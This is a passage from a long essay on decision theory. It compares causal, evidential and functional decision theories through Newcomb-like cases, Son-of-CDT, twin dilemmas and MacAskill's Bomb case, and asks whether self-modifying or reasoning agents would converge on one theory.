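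Yudkowsky agreed up to a point. He thought people could plausibly get away with using CDT in a first system built for one limited task, provided that the system considered only things nearby in space, time and probability, was not superintelligent in every domain, and could not freely modify itself. Without those limits, he expected an agent following FDT or something like it to take nearly everything from a CDT agent and its successors.

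His example was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a way to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Suppose the proposer follows CDT and knows that the responder will reject anything below $9.99. The proposer treats that policy as fixed, and a cent is better than nothing, so it offers $9.99. The responder can foresee this, which is why the policy pays. The same policy would earn the responder nothing against a proposer that never offered more than $5.

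Cohen asked why the CDT agent could not turn itself into such a stubborn proposer before any rival existed. According to Yudkowsky, the agent would predict that the rival would hold out against whatever successor the agent built. Given that prediction, a stubborn successor would get nothing and a yielding one would get a cent, so CDT favours the yielding one. The rival holds out because it has worked out that a CDT agent would reason this way. Existing first doesn't help the CDT agent, because it adapts to the rival's policy without taking into account that its own way of choosing encouraged that policy. It turns down the patch in Retro Blackmail for the same reason.

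The argument is coherent but depends on several demanding assumptions. The original agent must predict the policy of a rival that nobody has built yet, the rival must recognise what kind of agent the successor is, and the two must meet.

Cohen doubted that the rival could say which agents count as a CDT agent's descendants. If every agent that came into being after a CDT agent counts, then everybody is a descendant, since some human being has surely followed CDT already. He later tried two narrower definitions. The rival might count agents whose goals resemble those of an earlier CDT agent, but that would include every system with human-like goals. Or it might count agents that a CDT agent made on purpose, agents that those agents made on purpose, and so on. That would include any AI system with a causal decision theorist among its engineers or their parents. Under all three definitions,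 the rival would bully practically everyone, whatever theory they started from.

Yudkowsky replied that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm, about as well defined as CDT itself, so a rival that can read code could recognise it without knowing its origin. Cohen was not persuaded, because CDT selects a successor by its results. If the rival would treat some available design fairly, the CDT agent has a causal reason to adopt it. The exploit therefore works only if the rival holds out even against a design that it would treat fairly if somebody else had built it, so who built the design matters again.

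A narrower test of ancestry would avoid Cohen's absurd results. The rival gains by holding out against stubborn successors only if this policy would lead the builder to make a yielding one instead. A builder that predicts the rival and adapts to it meets that condition. An engineer's grandmother who believed in CDT does not, because she never predicted the rival, so holding out against her stubborn descendants would only cost the rival its $5. Cohen's objection therefore leaves the exploit possible but shows that it works only against the few agents that foresee a rival's policy and fit their successors to it.

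Cohen also observed that such a rival breaks a fairness assumption like the one described earlier, which Yudkowsky and Soares make too. He gave this little weight because he thinks unfair problems also matter.

Another participant, Linda Linsefors, asked how the rival would know the successor's history. If the successor can hide its origin, or just leave the rival unsure of it, then a CDT agent has an ordinary causal reason to make the successor stubborn. Suppose the rival thinks the proposer will give way with probability h and will otherwise offer only $5. Holding out is worth $9.99 × h to the rival, and being willing to accept $5 is worth $5, so the rival should hold out only if h is above 50.05%. Linsefors's reply succeeds if the rival is uncertain enough that h is no higher than that. It fails if the rival has a copy of the original code, or can infer from other evidence that a CDT agent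 probably built the successor.

Cohen's last reply was that a first system with unlimited abilities would make sure nobody built a rival. He added that even with a limited system, he would not count the outcome as a win unless it did the same. On those assumptions, he is right about every rival the system can reach. He admitted that resting his case on this point would concede a lot. The successor would still give in if it ever met the right opponent, and its makers would be relying on its power to keep such opponents from existing. But if it has that power, the weakness never shows in its behavior.

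### A general resolve

People can't protect themselves by ruling the world, but they may not need to. The example of the dying traveller who pays at the cash machine comes from Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-Style Decision Theory as "Commitment Theory"* (July 2026). Schmied starts with a blackmail case much like the simpler one with the virus, except that the blackmailer threatens to publish an embarrassing fact about you. Everyone agrees that you should bind yourself to refuse if you can do so before the blackmailer decides whether to threaten you.

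Schmied proposes committing now to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to, instead of handling one problem at a time. He calls this general resolve "the great commitment". It requires no drug or access to one's own code. He compares it to telling yourself in the evening to get up early, which can be enough to get you out of bed even if you don't feel like it in the morning. People can work out later exactly which situations the commitment covers. Schmied thinks that anyone who makes it starts following FDT for practical purposes, without having to believe that leaving $1,000 behind is rational.

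A causal decision theorist who makes such a commitment seems to end up with Son-of-CDT instead, including its exception for old predictions. In a discussion of *Can You Control the Past?*, an essay about Newcomb-like problems, the commenter dxu had already made this point about people who precommit just by deciding to. Yudkowsky raised the same objection to Schmied's proposal and added that Son-of-CDT loses every race to commit first.

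Schmied answers that people face "basically no Son-of-CDT issue", because nobody has predicted their earlier selves precisely enough for the exception to matter. The predictor would have had to distinguish a person who was going to make the great commitment from one who was going to adopt FDT, which he finds hard to imagine because the two are so similar.

Schmied is right to ask how fine-grained the prediction was. Suppose a predictor examined someone last year, before she had committed to anything. Let q be the probability that the opaque box is full if she is going to make no exception for old predictions, minus the probability that it is full if she is going to make one. Making no exception then gains her an expected $1,000,000 × q and costs her $1,000, so by FDT's standard the exception is a mistake only if q is above 0.1%. If the predictor could tell only that she was the type to make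 some commitment, q is zero, and she should take both boxes by FDT's standard too.

The 0.1% threshold is low because of the sizes of Newcomb's prizes. If the transparent box held half as much as the opaque one, q would have to be above 50%. Schmied is probably right about people, mainly because hardly anyone stands to gain or lose a fortune based on an old prediction of how they would settle a puzzle in decision theory, and less because such predictions are impossible. He extends the claim to almost all agents in the universe, which is much more doubtful. Some of those agents may be programs, and anyone who has a program's code can run it to see what it will do.

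One reader of the proposal pointed out a further limit, which is that, judged by what you know today, you benefit from committing yourself only about things you have yet to learn. By that standard, someone who has already seen the coin land heads in a counterfactual mugging gains nothing from a commitment that covers the toss.

Schmied describes decision theory as the study of which choices are rational, and commitment theory as the study of how to force one's future self to be irrational. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, objected to the whole approach because he thinks it gives up the meaning of "rational" too early. He thinks there may be a more elegant account of rationality on which one should simply do the rational thing at all times, and that finding it is a central aim of theories like UDT. He considers settling what "rational" means much more important than making the theories' recommendations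 easier to accept, partly because he has little idea what the theories recommend in practice.

Schmied largely agreed. He does not want people who already accept FDT to switch to his framing, and he thinks it ultimately fails because nobody can justify these choices without metaphysics. He meant the framing as a way to start a conversation with a smaller claim. He also suggested that rationality might have two facets, one concerned with choices and one with commitments. Dai answered that such a compromise would be worth making only if it were easy to take back, and asked whether Schmied had tried it on anyone, which he had not.

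Dai's objection leaves open whether people who disagree about rationality could still act alike. Someone who makes the great commitment while believing R_CDT is in Ruth's position, and no argument has moved her towards Colin's. But Dai's remark about practice counts against the claim that they would always act alike. The commitment is to do what "would have been good" to precommit to, and CDT and EDT evaluate that differently. As long as the details stay vague, two people can make the same commitment but use different theories to work out what it requires.

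### Where an old correlation would show

In a later discussion on LessWrong, one participant argued that decision theories are more like values than beliefs about facts, so there is no reason to expect intelligent agents to converge on one. Another expected a lot of convergence, but only under certain conditions, as happens with people who start from different probabilities and see the same evidence. The second participant guessed that all actual minds might belong to a single group, and added that nobody had studied the question.

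An agent's starting theory shows in its behaviour only if the agent deals with someone whose conduct is correlated with its own choice and the agent's rewrite did not influence that correlation.

**Copies already made.** In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, copies that started from CDT and missed their chance to rewrite themselves each got 1. Copies that started from EDT would each treat their own cooperation as evidence of the other's, so both would cooperate and get 2. The results differ only if each copy cares about its own score. Two cooperators produce a total of 4, one produces 3 and none produces 2, so cooperating adds 1 whatever the other copy does. If both copies want the highest total, CDT therefore recommends cooperating too.

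The copies must also be unable to influence each other. If each could read the other's code before the game and respond to it, a copy might rewrite itself to cooperate only with programs that do the same, which would give the other a causal reason to make the same change. An owner who could edit both copies would also remove the difference. In the LessWrong discussion, the participant who expected convergence warned that relying on CDT leads to bad predictions about coordination among many copies of an AI system. The warning applies to copies that have separate interests and cannot observe one another, but much less to copies working towards a shared goal.

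When someone has already read the agent's source code, that reader must keep relying on the old code. The reader must also be able to predict from it what the agent will become and how the resulting agent will choose, and then act on that prediction in a way that matters to the agent.

One of Cohen's critics expected dilemmas like this during the development of AI, when people can run a system's code to predict its behaviour. Any test that developers carry out before the system rewrites itself would then be an old prediction. The starting theory could leave a mark if developers later decided how to treat the system based only on that test, but not if they tested the successor again and used the new results.

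Two agents with shared ancestry or training, such as two people with the same teachers or two AI systems that learned from the same data, are alike in some ways and not in others, and their similarity has to extend to the choice they face. In the two-player dilemma, EDT recommends cooperating only if doing so raises the probability that the other player cooperates by more than 50 percentage points, after allowing for everything the agent already knows about itself. Few pairs of strangers are similar enough to meet that condition.

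In large groups, a much weaker correlation is enough. Suppose each of 1,001 people can pay $1 to give every other person 2 cents. If everyone pays, each ends up $19 ahead. Someone following EDT should pay if her paying is evidence that raises each other person's probability of paying by more than 5 percentage points, since 1,000 × 0.05 × $0.02 is $1. In a group of 100,001, the threshold falls to 0.05 percentage points. An agent that started from CDT doesn't pay in either group if all its similarity to the others dates from before it rewrote itself. An agent following FDT pays only if enough of the others decide by something close to its own reasoning, and a shared birthplace would not establish that.

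This difference would be hard to see in everyday life. Reputation, law and affection give causal decision theorists plenty of reasons to contribute, so an observer would need a case in which giving was anonymous and could not influence anyone.

**Agents too distant to influence.** If the universe is large enough, it may contain agents who reason much as we do but are too far away for any signal to pass between us. Under EDT, giving some weight to their values is evidence that they are giving some weight to ours, and both sides could gain. This idea is called evidential cooperation in large worlds. CDT gives the correlation no weight, and neither does its successor, because no rewrite at any date could affect what those agents do. This case therefore persists over time, unlike those involving old scans, which go out of date, or old copies, which stop running.

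For this to change what an agent does, the distant agents must exist, and their choices must be correlated closely enough with the agent's own. Each side must also care about what happens in places it cannot affect, and have some idea of what the other side values. An agent that started from EDT would then spend some of its resources on the distant agents' values, while one that started from CDT would not. Garfinkel had something like this in mind when he became less sure that rival criteria recommend the same designs. He still thought the criteria agree about Newcomb's problem and about building twins, but suspected that they might disagree about cooperation without causal contact.

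Schmied at first treated distant agents as the one exception to his claim about people. He withdrew the exception after a commenter questioned it, reasoning that cooperating with distant agents takes no commitment, only a correct view of what varies with one's choice. But CDT and EDT disagree about what varies with one's choice. Two people could both make the great commitment, and only the one who started from EDT would cooperate with the distant agents. When another reader raised this, Schmied replied that CDT would also recommend cooperating if it used logical counterfactuals, which concern what would be true if the agent's reasoning had a different output. That amended theory is much closer to FDT than to CDT.

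One critic told Cohen that a system built on CDT might fail to create most of the value it could, since most of what exists may lie beyond its influence. Cohen replied that nobody can improve such places. He argued that adopting FDT changes which algorithm a person's brain runs, but not what any algorithm outputs. He thought the question deserved perhaps 0.1% of AI safety resources. If Cohen is right, an agent that started from CDT loses nothing by ignoring distant agents, although it would still behave differently from one that started from EDT.

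## The view that argument can take an agent where self-modification cannot

An agent running Son-of-CDT will never remove its exception for old predictions, because the exception is correct by the standard the agent uses to judge rewrites. Wei Dai thinks an agent could still remove it by reasoning about decision theory the way philosophers do.

Dai made the point in 2012, in the comments on *General purpose intelligence*, a draft paper by Stuart Armstrong that defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Dai contrasted an AI system that can improve its decision theory through philosophical reasoning with one that starts from CDT, changes into "XDT" (his name for Son-of-CDT), and is then stuck with it. Another commenter thought philosophy was unnecessary, because a CDT agent that learns about Newcomb's problem in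 advance can predict that it would do better with timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, and switch to that. Dai answered that the agent would switch to XDT, which is closer to the timeless theory but still worse. An agent following XDT gives no weight to correlations with agents who lived before the rewrite, or to correlations with agents in other possible worlds, which matter in counterfactual mugging. The commenter agreed.

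Dai suspected that the philosophical ability that lets an agent improve its decision theory would also lead it to revise its goals. He considered the minds that people can observe or reason clearly about: humans, animals, narrow AI systems and idealised utility maximisers. Those that can improve their decision theory through philosophy also tend to choose their goals that way, and a single ability might explain both. For instance, philosophers dislike arbitrariness, and a sufficiently able one might decide that every goal except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain is arbitrary. Dai did not predict this, but he thought Armstrong went too far in calling convergence on goals very unlikely. Armstrong replied that he could see philosophical progress on how to decide given a goal, but none on how to have better goals. Dai's correlation is also weak evidence, since humans are the only minds on his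 list that revise either their decision theory or their goals through philosophy.

In the 2026 LessWrong discussion where one participant compared decision theories to values, someone asked why early AI safety researchers thought they had to solve decision theory themselves, when a self-improving system could find and repair the flaws in its own theory. Dai agreed that the system should ideally do this work, provided it did good philosophy and did not just consult its current theory. He thought any theory people come up with now may have a flaw that other agents can exploit, so he would rather spend superhuman amounts of computation on philosophy than on running any particular theory, at least until that work produced reasons to do otherwise.

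Dai worries mainly that the system would do the philosophy badly. He is less afraid that it would settle on CDT or Son-of-CDT than that it would make a subtler mistake, such as simulating a rival for so long that the rival gains by committing to accept only a deal in its own favour. He therefore cares a great deal about metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how it works. In Forethought's *Could AI Help Solve Philosophy?*, he discusses whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI systems to answer crucial questions about the long-run future.

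### Judgements, principles and repairs

Philosophers commonly describe such reasoning as Nelson Goodman did in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), where he discussed how anyone could justify the rules of deduction and induction. In his view, people justify a rule by showing that it fits the particular inferences they accept, and justify an inference by showing that it follows the rules. When a rule and an inference conflict, they give up whichever they are less willing to keep. Goodman admitted that this is circular but did not think the circle was vicious. John Rawls applied the method to principles of justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state it aims at.

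Colin's change of mind can be set out in the same way. He starts by judging that an agent who might have the smoking lesion should smoke, and that nobody should stay away from the doctor merely to avoid evidence of illness. He then looks for a general principle that would explain these judgements. R_CDT explains them well, because in both cases the agent cannot affect the thing it fears.

The agent next considers the conflict that bothered him: R_CDT recommends two-boxing but also recommends paying to become a one-boxer. He looks for a fault in the principle and decides that R_CDT wrongly treats the predictor's model of his reasoning as unconnected to the reasoning itself. He could instead have concluded, as most causal decision theorists do, that his discomfort was the mistake.

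R_FDT fixes that fault. Colin then checks whether the fix conflicts with the judgements he began with. It still lets the agent smoke, so his judgements and his principle are consistent again, at least until he meets another case where they conflict.

Examining an objection to a decision theory sometimes weakens the objection. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote *Can You Control the Past?*, used to regard the smoking lesion as a fairly decisive reason to reject EDT. He became less sure when he thought about how a lesion would make people smoke. If it gives them a desire to smoke that they can notice, noticing it already gives them the evidence that they have the lesion. Smoking adds no further evidence, so EDT lets them smoke, an argument known as the tickle defence. Carlsmith still thinks EDT gives the wrong answer in some versions where the agent cannot observe what the lesion is doing.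 He kept his judgement that one should smoke, but he no longer thought it counted so heavily against EDT.

### A causal decision theorist who takes one box

Wolfgang Spohn developed his own version of CDT in his 1976 doctoral thesis and was for many years, in his words, an "ardent two-boxer". When asked why one-boxers end up richer, two-boxers usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality and a rational agent can do nothing about it. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) reports that he came to find this reply self-pitying and wrong: "this must be poor rationality that complains about the reward for irrationality." Rather than adopt EDT, he concluded that causal decision theorists had been representing the problem incorrectly, and he first presented the corrected version in 2003.

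The drawing is a causal graph, which has a point for each thing that matters and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In the standard graph of Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the act to the money and another from the prediction to the money, but no arrow connects the act and the prediction. Spohn thinks two principles characterise the kind of CDT he favours. The agent assigns no probabilities to the acts it is choosing between, and nothing in its graph causes those acts, because the agent sets them itself. Anything the act does not cause, including the prediction, therefore has the same probability whichever act the agent considers, so two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than one-boxing.

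This graph leaves out the decision. Spohn uses "decision" to mean the whole state of mind, made up of beliefs and desires, that ends in an intention to act. Most writers use "choice" for both the deciding and the doing, and so overlook that a decision can come long before the act and can have effects besides the act.

Spohn thinks the point is easiest to see in the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist will give you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and the money depends only on the scan, so you need not drink to get it. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and since you know this now, it seems you cannot honestly intend to. Spohn thinks you can still decide before midnight to drink, because $10,000 is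 worth a few hours of illness. Being decided, in his sense, includes refusing to reconsider, so at noon you drink without thinking about it again. Your decision has caused both the scan result and the drinking.

Ellery Eells had already added the decision to the graph of Newcomb's problem in 1982. In his version, an unknown earlier factor causes both the prediction and the decision, and the decision causes the act. The agent knows what it is deciding, so the act gives it no further evidence about the earlier factor or the prediction. It should therefore take both boxes, which is the usual answer. Spohn removes the unknown factor and lets the decision influence the prediction.

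| Graph | What causes what | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The act and the prediction each affect the money | Both boxes |
| Eells | An earlier factor affects the prediction and the decision, and the decision causes the act | Both boxes |
| Spohn | The decision affects the prediction and causes the act | One box |

In the last graph, deciding to take one box has the same advantage as Ruth's rewrite on Monday, because the decision comes before the prediction and helps cause it.

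The hard part is getting from there to a conclusion about the act, which is what CDT evaluates. Spohn does this by deleting the decision from the graph. The decision is a common cause of the prediction and the act, which remain correlated after it is deleted, so the rules for simplifying a graph put an arrow between them. Normally that arrow runs from the earlier effect, the prediction, to the later one, the act. But CDT also removes every arrow that leads into an act, because the agent is supposed to set the act. With the arrow in that direction, the link would disappear and CDT would again recommend two-boxing.

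Spohn therefore changes the rule. When the deleted cause is the agent's own decision, the new arrow always runs from the act to the decision's other effect, even if that effect came first. An arrow in this direction survives, so the probability of the million is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing, and ordinary expected utility favours one box. He calls it a "shadow arrow" because it marks the place of a common cause and does not mean that the act affects the past. The arrow would have survived under the normal rule if the other effect had come after the act, and Spohn sees no reason why timing should matter when the causal structure is the same.

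The agent's knowledge of its own decision could undermine this link, as it could in Eells's graph. Spohn accepts that the agent has this knowledge but leaves it out of the simplified model because he holds that a belief about what one is deciding plays no part in making the decision.

He claims to have kept everything essential to CDT. Both of his principles still hold in the simplified graph, and a mere correlation still carries no weight. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he says that people who have the desire should smoke. His advice differs in a third kind of case, where the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking. A rational person in that case should not have the desire, and so should not smoke. On his view, an agent's correlation with something else matters only when the agent's own decision produces the correlation.

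A two-boxer could accept the larger graph and still reject the new rule for simplifying it. Suppose an agent has decided on one box and the predictor has observed this. The agent could then expect $991,000 from taking both boxes, instead of $990,000 from taking one. Standard CDT holds the earlier decision fixed and recommends taking both. Spohn excludes this comparison because an agent that expects to decide again about the same act has not really decided the first time. His conclusion therefore depends on evaluating the decision and the act together. His position is close to that of Ruth, who also gets the million by settling the matter early, but she thinks the act she has bound herself to is irrational, while he thinks it is rational because the decision behind it was.

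Spohn himself raises the main objection, which is about timing. In the toxin puzzle, the scientist asks you to decide early. In Newcomb's problem, you usually hear about the boxes when you are standing in front of them, long after the prediction, so it seems that you can only decide too late to have influenced the predictor. Spohn answers that you may have been committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and that deliberation only reveals this to you. Similarly, most people believed that there were no polar bears in Africa before anyone asked them. He concedes that this answer may be a weak part of his account, but insists that it is the only weak part.

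The answer is believable for somebody who would always have taken one box on hearing the problem, but it does not work for Spohn himself. Suppose a predictor had examined him in 1980, when he was committed to two-boxing, correctly foreseen his change of mind, and filled a box that he opened thirty years later. The predictor may have noticed some feature of his mind that already made the change likely, but that feature would be an earlier cause of both the prediction and his eventual decision. This is Eells's graph, for which Spohn agrees that two-boxing is right. So his theory's recommendation still depends on when the agent became committed.

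His change of mind was also smaller than Colin's. He decided that causal decision theorists, himself included, had misunderstood what R_CDT implies, not that R_CDT was false.

### Two rooms and two whiteboards

Carlsmith rejects CDT itself, and the case he finds most convincing involves no predictor. In it, you are a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy of you, take it far away, and give you both identical inputs. Each of you can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for yourself.

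You cannot influence your copy, so CDT recommends taking the $1,000. If you are 99% sure that the copy will do that too, CDT values taking at $11,000 and sending at $10,000. The difference is $1,000 whatever probability you initially assign to the copy's choice.

Carlsmith objects to the $10,000 figure because it averages in an outcome in which you send the million and your copy does not. That outcome is impossible. The two systems run the same code on the same inputs, so they must do the same thing. If you send the million, your copy sends one too, and you get a million dollars for certain. The only possible results are a million each or a thousand each, and he thinks it is "totally crazy" to choose the thousand.

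He illustrates the connection by putting a whiteboard in each room. Whatever you write on yours also appears on the copy's. If someone offered you ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, you would fail, however inventive you were. You therefore have a kind of control over the other board, although nothing travels between the rooms.

This case avoids several of the usual replies. Nobody is rewarding irrationality, since the only other party is a system exactly like you. Being unsure which of the two systems you are does not help CDT either. Neal takes one box from a predictor who simulates the agent because of that kind of uncertainty. Here, though, each twin cares only about its own money, and taking the thousand gives it $1,000 more whichever twin it is.

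Two-boxers can still reply, as they do about perfect predictors, that a twin that sends a million and receives a million would have been $1,000 richer if it had taken the thousand, because its act would not have changed what the other twin did. Carlsmith finds the resulting advice so implausible that he gives up the principle behind it, but he does not show that the reply is false. In Goodman's terms, a rule conflicts with a judgement, and Carlsmith is less willing to give up the judgement. His argument gives much less reason to abandon the rule if one does not find taking the thousand absurd.

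Carlsmith thinks the argument still applies if the twins are not perfect copies, whether because the copying introduced small errors or because one has a blue hat and the other a red one, so long as their choices remain strongly correlated. For EDT, even a slight correlation can be enough. A million dollars is a thousand times as much as a thousand, so sending is better if it raises the probability that the other twin sends by more than 0.1 percentage points. A light showing that your copy had already chosen might weaken the correlation more than a difference in hats, because some people begin to reason differently when they see such a light.

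It is less clear how Spohn's theory applies to the twins' case. Suppose the copying takes place on Monday and each twin decides on Friday. The original system's state on Monday is then a common cause of both decisions, and neither decision causes the other. This is the same structure as Eells's graph, so on Spohn's theory each twin should take the thousand. They should send the million if the original committed itself before the copying. Spohn could again say that the original had been committed all along, but Carlsmith does not need to, because he thinks the case for sending is equally good before and after the copying.

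### Why no cut-off date remains

Ruth's exception took effect when she rewrote herself, but a conclusion about rationality has no starting date. If Colin becomes convinced on Tuesday that R_FDT is true, he will think it was just as true on Monday, so he will apply it to old predictions as well as new ones.

Becoming convinced may even be a bad choice by the standard of his old theory, R_CDT. If the predictor examined Colin on Monday, reading Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on Tuesday will make him leave $1,000 behind on Friday and, according to R_CDT, gain him nothing. He would not have read the paper if he had considered only the expected effect on his winnings, but he wanted to know whether R_CDT was true.

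The same kind of change could protect the agent in Retro Blackmail. Suppose the agent's original code would lead it to believe R_FDT after reflection. The researcher, who predicts the agent's behavior from that code, would foresee both the new belief and the refusal to pay, and so would not release the virus. This holds even though the researcher obtained the code before the agent changed its mind.

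The convinced agent does not take one box in every case, however. It still has to ask whether the prediction depended on its reasoning.

| When and how the predictor examined the agent | Ruth, rewritten by CDT | Colin, convinced of R_FDT | Someone convinced by Spohn |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the change, by modelling the agent's reasoning | One box | One box | One box |
| Before the change, by modelling where the agent's reasoning would lead | Both boxes | One box | One box only if already committed by then |
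| Before the change, from nationality alone | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes |

The twin case has the same limit. If both twins read Carlsmith's argument on Friday and are convinced, both send the million. But suppose only one twin reads it and knows that the other hasn't. The other twin still follows CDT and will take the thousand. The twin who read the argument is now using reasoning that the other never went through, so if she follows FDT, she should take the thousand as well. Her decision depends on whether the other twin, or the predictor, would have followed the argument to the same conclusion. The date of the copying or the scan matters only so far as it affects that.

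Philosophical revision can also remove dispositions that self-modification would carry over from EDT. An agent that has already seen the $1 million and then accepts UDT will leave the $1,000 behind, whereas EDT's successor would take it.

### What convergence by argument would require

Argument could lead agents with different starting theories to the same theory only if they shared a standard for judging arguments. Carlsmith's case persuades people who find it absurd to take the thousand. Dai's dislike of arbitrariness might be a more general standard, and it seems to apply to Son-of-CDT, whose cut-off date depends only on when the agent first had the chance to rewrite itself. An agent that disliked arbitrariness might well give up that date. But an agent following CDT would not consider the date arbitrary, since it separates what the rewrite could influence from what it could not. A shared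 dislike of arbitrariness would therefore lead agents to the same theory only if they also agreed about what is arbitrary, and that agreement may depend on their starting theories.

Nobody has written such a standard down precisely enough to build into a machine. In 2012 Yudkowsky said that he distrusted any plan to have an AI system compute the answer to a philosophical question that its makers could not answer themselves. He thought these questions were hard because nobody knows which procedure would produce the right answer, not just because the calculation is too long for a human to finish, and that people who knew the procedure would probably need little computing power. This is a serious objection to relying on a machine's philosophy in practice, and it is close to Dai's own fear of bad philosophy. But it does not show that good philosophical reasoning would fail to make agents converge,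 since people recognise some good arguments without being able to say in general what makes an argument good.

The agents would also have to act on their conclusions. Colin's new belief changed which boxes he took, but a program could write essays defending R_FDT while a separate part of its code kept choosing by P_CDT. Better essays would not change its choices. A further question is whether argument can influence an agent that already acts on a fixed theory.

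Finally, the arguments would have to favour one answer over all the others. Armstrong doubted this when he tried to reconstruct Dai's reasoning from an earlier essay, *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*. As he understood it, Dai reasoned that some decision theories are objectively worse than others, so some are objectively better, and so one may be best. Armstrong pointed out that mathematicians can show some systems of axioms to be inferior because they contradict themselves, but this does not make any one system the best. He still counted the argument as slight evidence for Dai's view.

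Carlsmith's and Spohn's conclusions support Armstrong's caution. Carlsmith is much surer that CDT is wrong than of what should replace it. He finds EDT more attractive than many philosophers do, but suspects that a good version would have to follow the policy one would have wanted to commit to if one had known less, and he cannot say how much less. Spohn has a rule for problems with a single decision, such as Newcomb's, but he says he does not know the right general rule for an agent that will face several decisions in turn, and he thinks nobody does.

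Argument might still bring agents closer to agreement without leading them all to one theory. Suppose Carlsmith convinces several of them that CDT is wrong about the twins, but they still disagree about whether to leave the $1,000 behind when they can see the million. Each would send the million to a twin that had gone through the same reasoning, even if the copying happened years earlier.

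## The view that argument also depends on where the agent starts

Reflective equilibrium, the process of fitting principles and judgements to each other, has to start from some judgements. Two people with different, firmly held starting judgements could both reason carefully, reach internally consistent views, and still disagree. If that happens in decision theory, the outcome of philosophical revision also depends on where the agent starts, including its intuitions about cases and its standards for judging arguments.

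Carlsmith's twins make CDT's advice look absurd, and MacAskill has a case that does the same to FDT's.

### Bomb

In the case MacAskill presents in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and you will burn slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to find out which box you would take. She put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right, and her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. In her note, she wrote that she had predicted Right, and you can see the bomb. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

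Under CDT and EDT, you should pay the $100. Under FDT, you should take Left, because if your reasoning led to Left, the simulation's would have too, and the predictor would not have placed the bomb.

The reason for FDT's answer is easier to see if we compare policies before the prediction. We count death as a loss of D dollars and assume that the simulated version of you also sees a bomb.

| Policy on seeing a bomb in Left | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong (1 in 10²⁴) | Expected cost |
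|---|---|---|---|
| Take Right | Bomb in Left, you pay $100 | No bomb, you take Left for nothing | Almost exactly $100 |
| Take Left | No bomb, you take Left for nothing | Bomb in Left, you burn to death | D ÷ 10²⁴ |

Taking Left is the better policy unless D is more than $10²⁶, a hundred trillion trillion dollars. For someone who puts the loss at $10 million, the risk of burning has an expected cost of a thousandth of a trillionth of a cent.

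MacAskill does not dispute this arithmetic, but he objects that you are no longer choosing a policy, because you are looking at the bomb. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who is certain of their situation and of what each option would bring should take the option with the best result. Under Garfinkel's very similar principle, "Don't Make Things Worse", it is irrational to do something that will definitely make things worse. Taking Left breaks both principles, and MacAskill considers the recommendation to take it much less plausible than even the strangest recommendations of CDT and EDT. He thinks similar principles would hold even if people should only ever be nearly certain of what they see.

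Abram Demski, a co-author of *Understanding Trust*, replied that the objection treats a one in a trillion trillion outcome as certain. He compared it to a gambler who takes a bet with a one in a trillion trillion chance of losing, loses, and then complains that betting was irrational. In his view, anyone who poses a decision problem should consider how agents would come to face it, and should judge a theory by its expected results over that whole process. By this standard, choosing Left is correct, since almost everyone with that policy finds no bomb and keeps the $100.

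The comparison is not exact, because the gambler cannot take the bet back once the dice have fallen, but you can still take Right after reading the note. A follower of FDT will answer that people who would switch are the ones who usually find a bomb. That is true and a good reason to have the policy, but MacAskill was asking about the act.

MacAskill also tried to show that Demski's standard fails in ordinary life. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and preferred hummus. MacAskill argued that if we judge choices by your earlier expectations, you should eat the avocado. Demski answered convincingly that a policy can respond to what you learn, and that "eat whichever I turn out to like" was a better policy than "eat avocado whatever happens" even before you tasted them. The two standards lead to different choices only in cases like Bomb, where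 what you would do in a situation affects whether you get into it.

Part of the disagreement may be about values. One commenter on MacAskill's essay asked what the simulated version of you sees. If it sees no bomb, it takes Left, so a bomb can be there only because the predictor made a mistake. In that case, how you respond to a bomb had no influence on the predictor, and even UDT recommends Right. If the simulation does see a bomb, you cannot tell whether you are the simulation. Someone who cares only about what happens to themselves should still take Right, because the simulation ends as soon as it has chosen, while the real person would burn if they took Left. UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness, since it ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me".

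Another commenter replied that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. The first commenter agreed, but did not know what to say to someone who was still selfish and had made no such commitment. So two people could disagree about Bomb without either having made a mistake in reasoning. The first commenter thought this mattered for a decision theory for humans, but much less for designing AI systems, which need not be selfish in this way.

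### Where the arguments run out

Rob Bensinger gave Garfinkel two reasons not to rely on Don't Make Things Worse: people who follow the principle generally end up worse off, and an agent that follows CDT would rather rewrite itself to stop following CDT. Garfinkel accepted that CDT's self-effacement is some evidence against it as a criterion of rightness. But he thought UDT's violation of the principle was stronger evidence against UDT, and suspected that this violation is the main reason many philosophers find UDT implausible. Hearing that UDT violates the principle only very rarely did not change his mind much. He did not know how to argue for this weighting beyond reporting his intuition, and was unsure whether anyone could do more.

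Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar point, though his verdict is harsher. He refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he explains why he found the paper weak and thinks the theory is wrong. Suppose someone is threatening to ruin you by revealing a secret, and a single payment of $1 would stop them. Under FDT you should refuse, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since you are already being blackmailed and cannot choose not to be. He then concedes that this is not much of an objection: "Neither of us can prove that their judgement is right from neutral premises."

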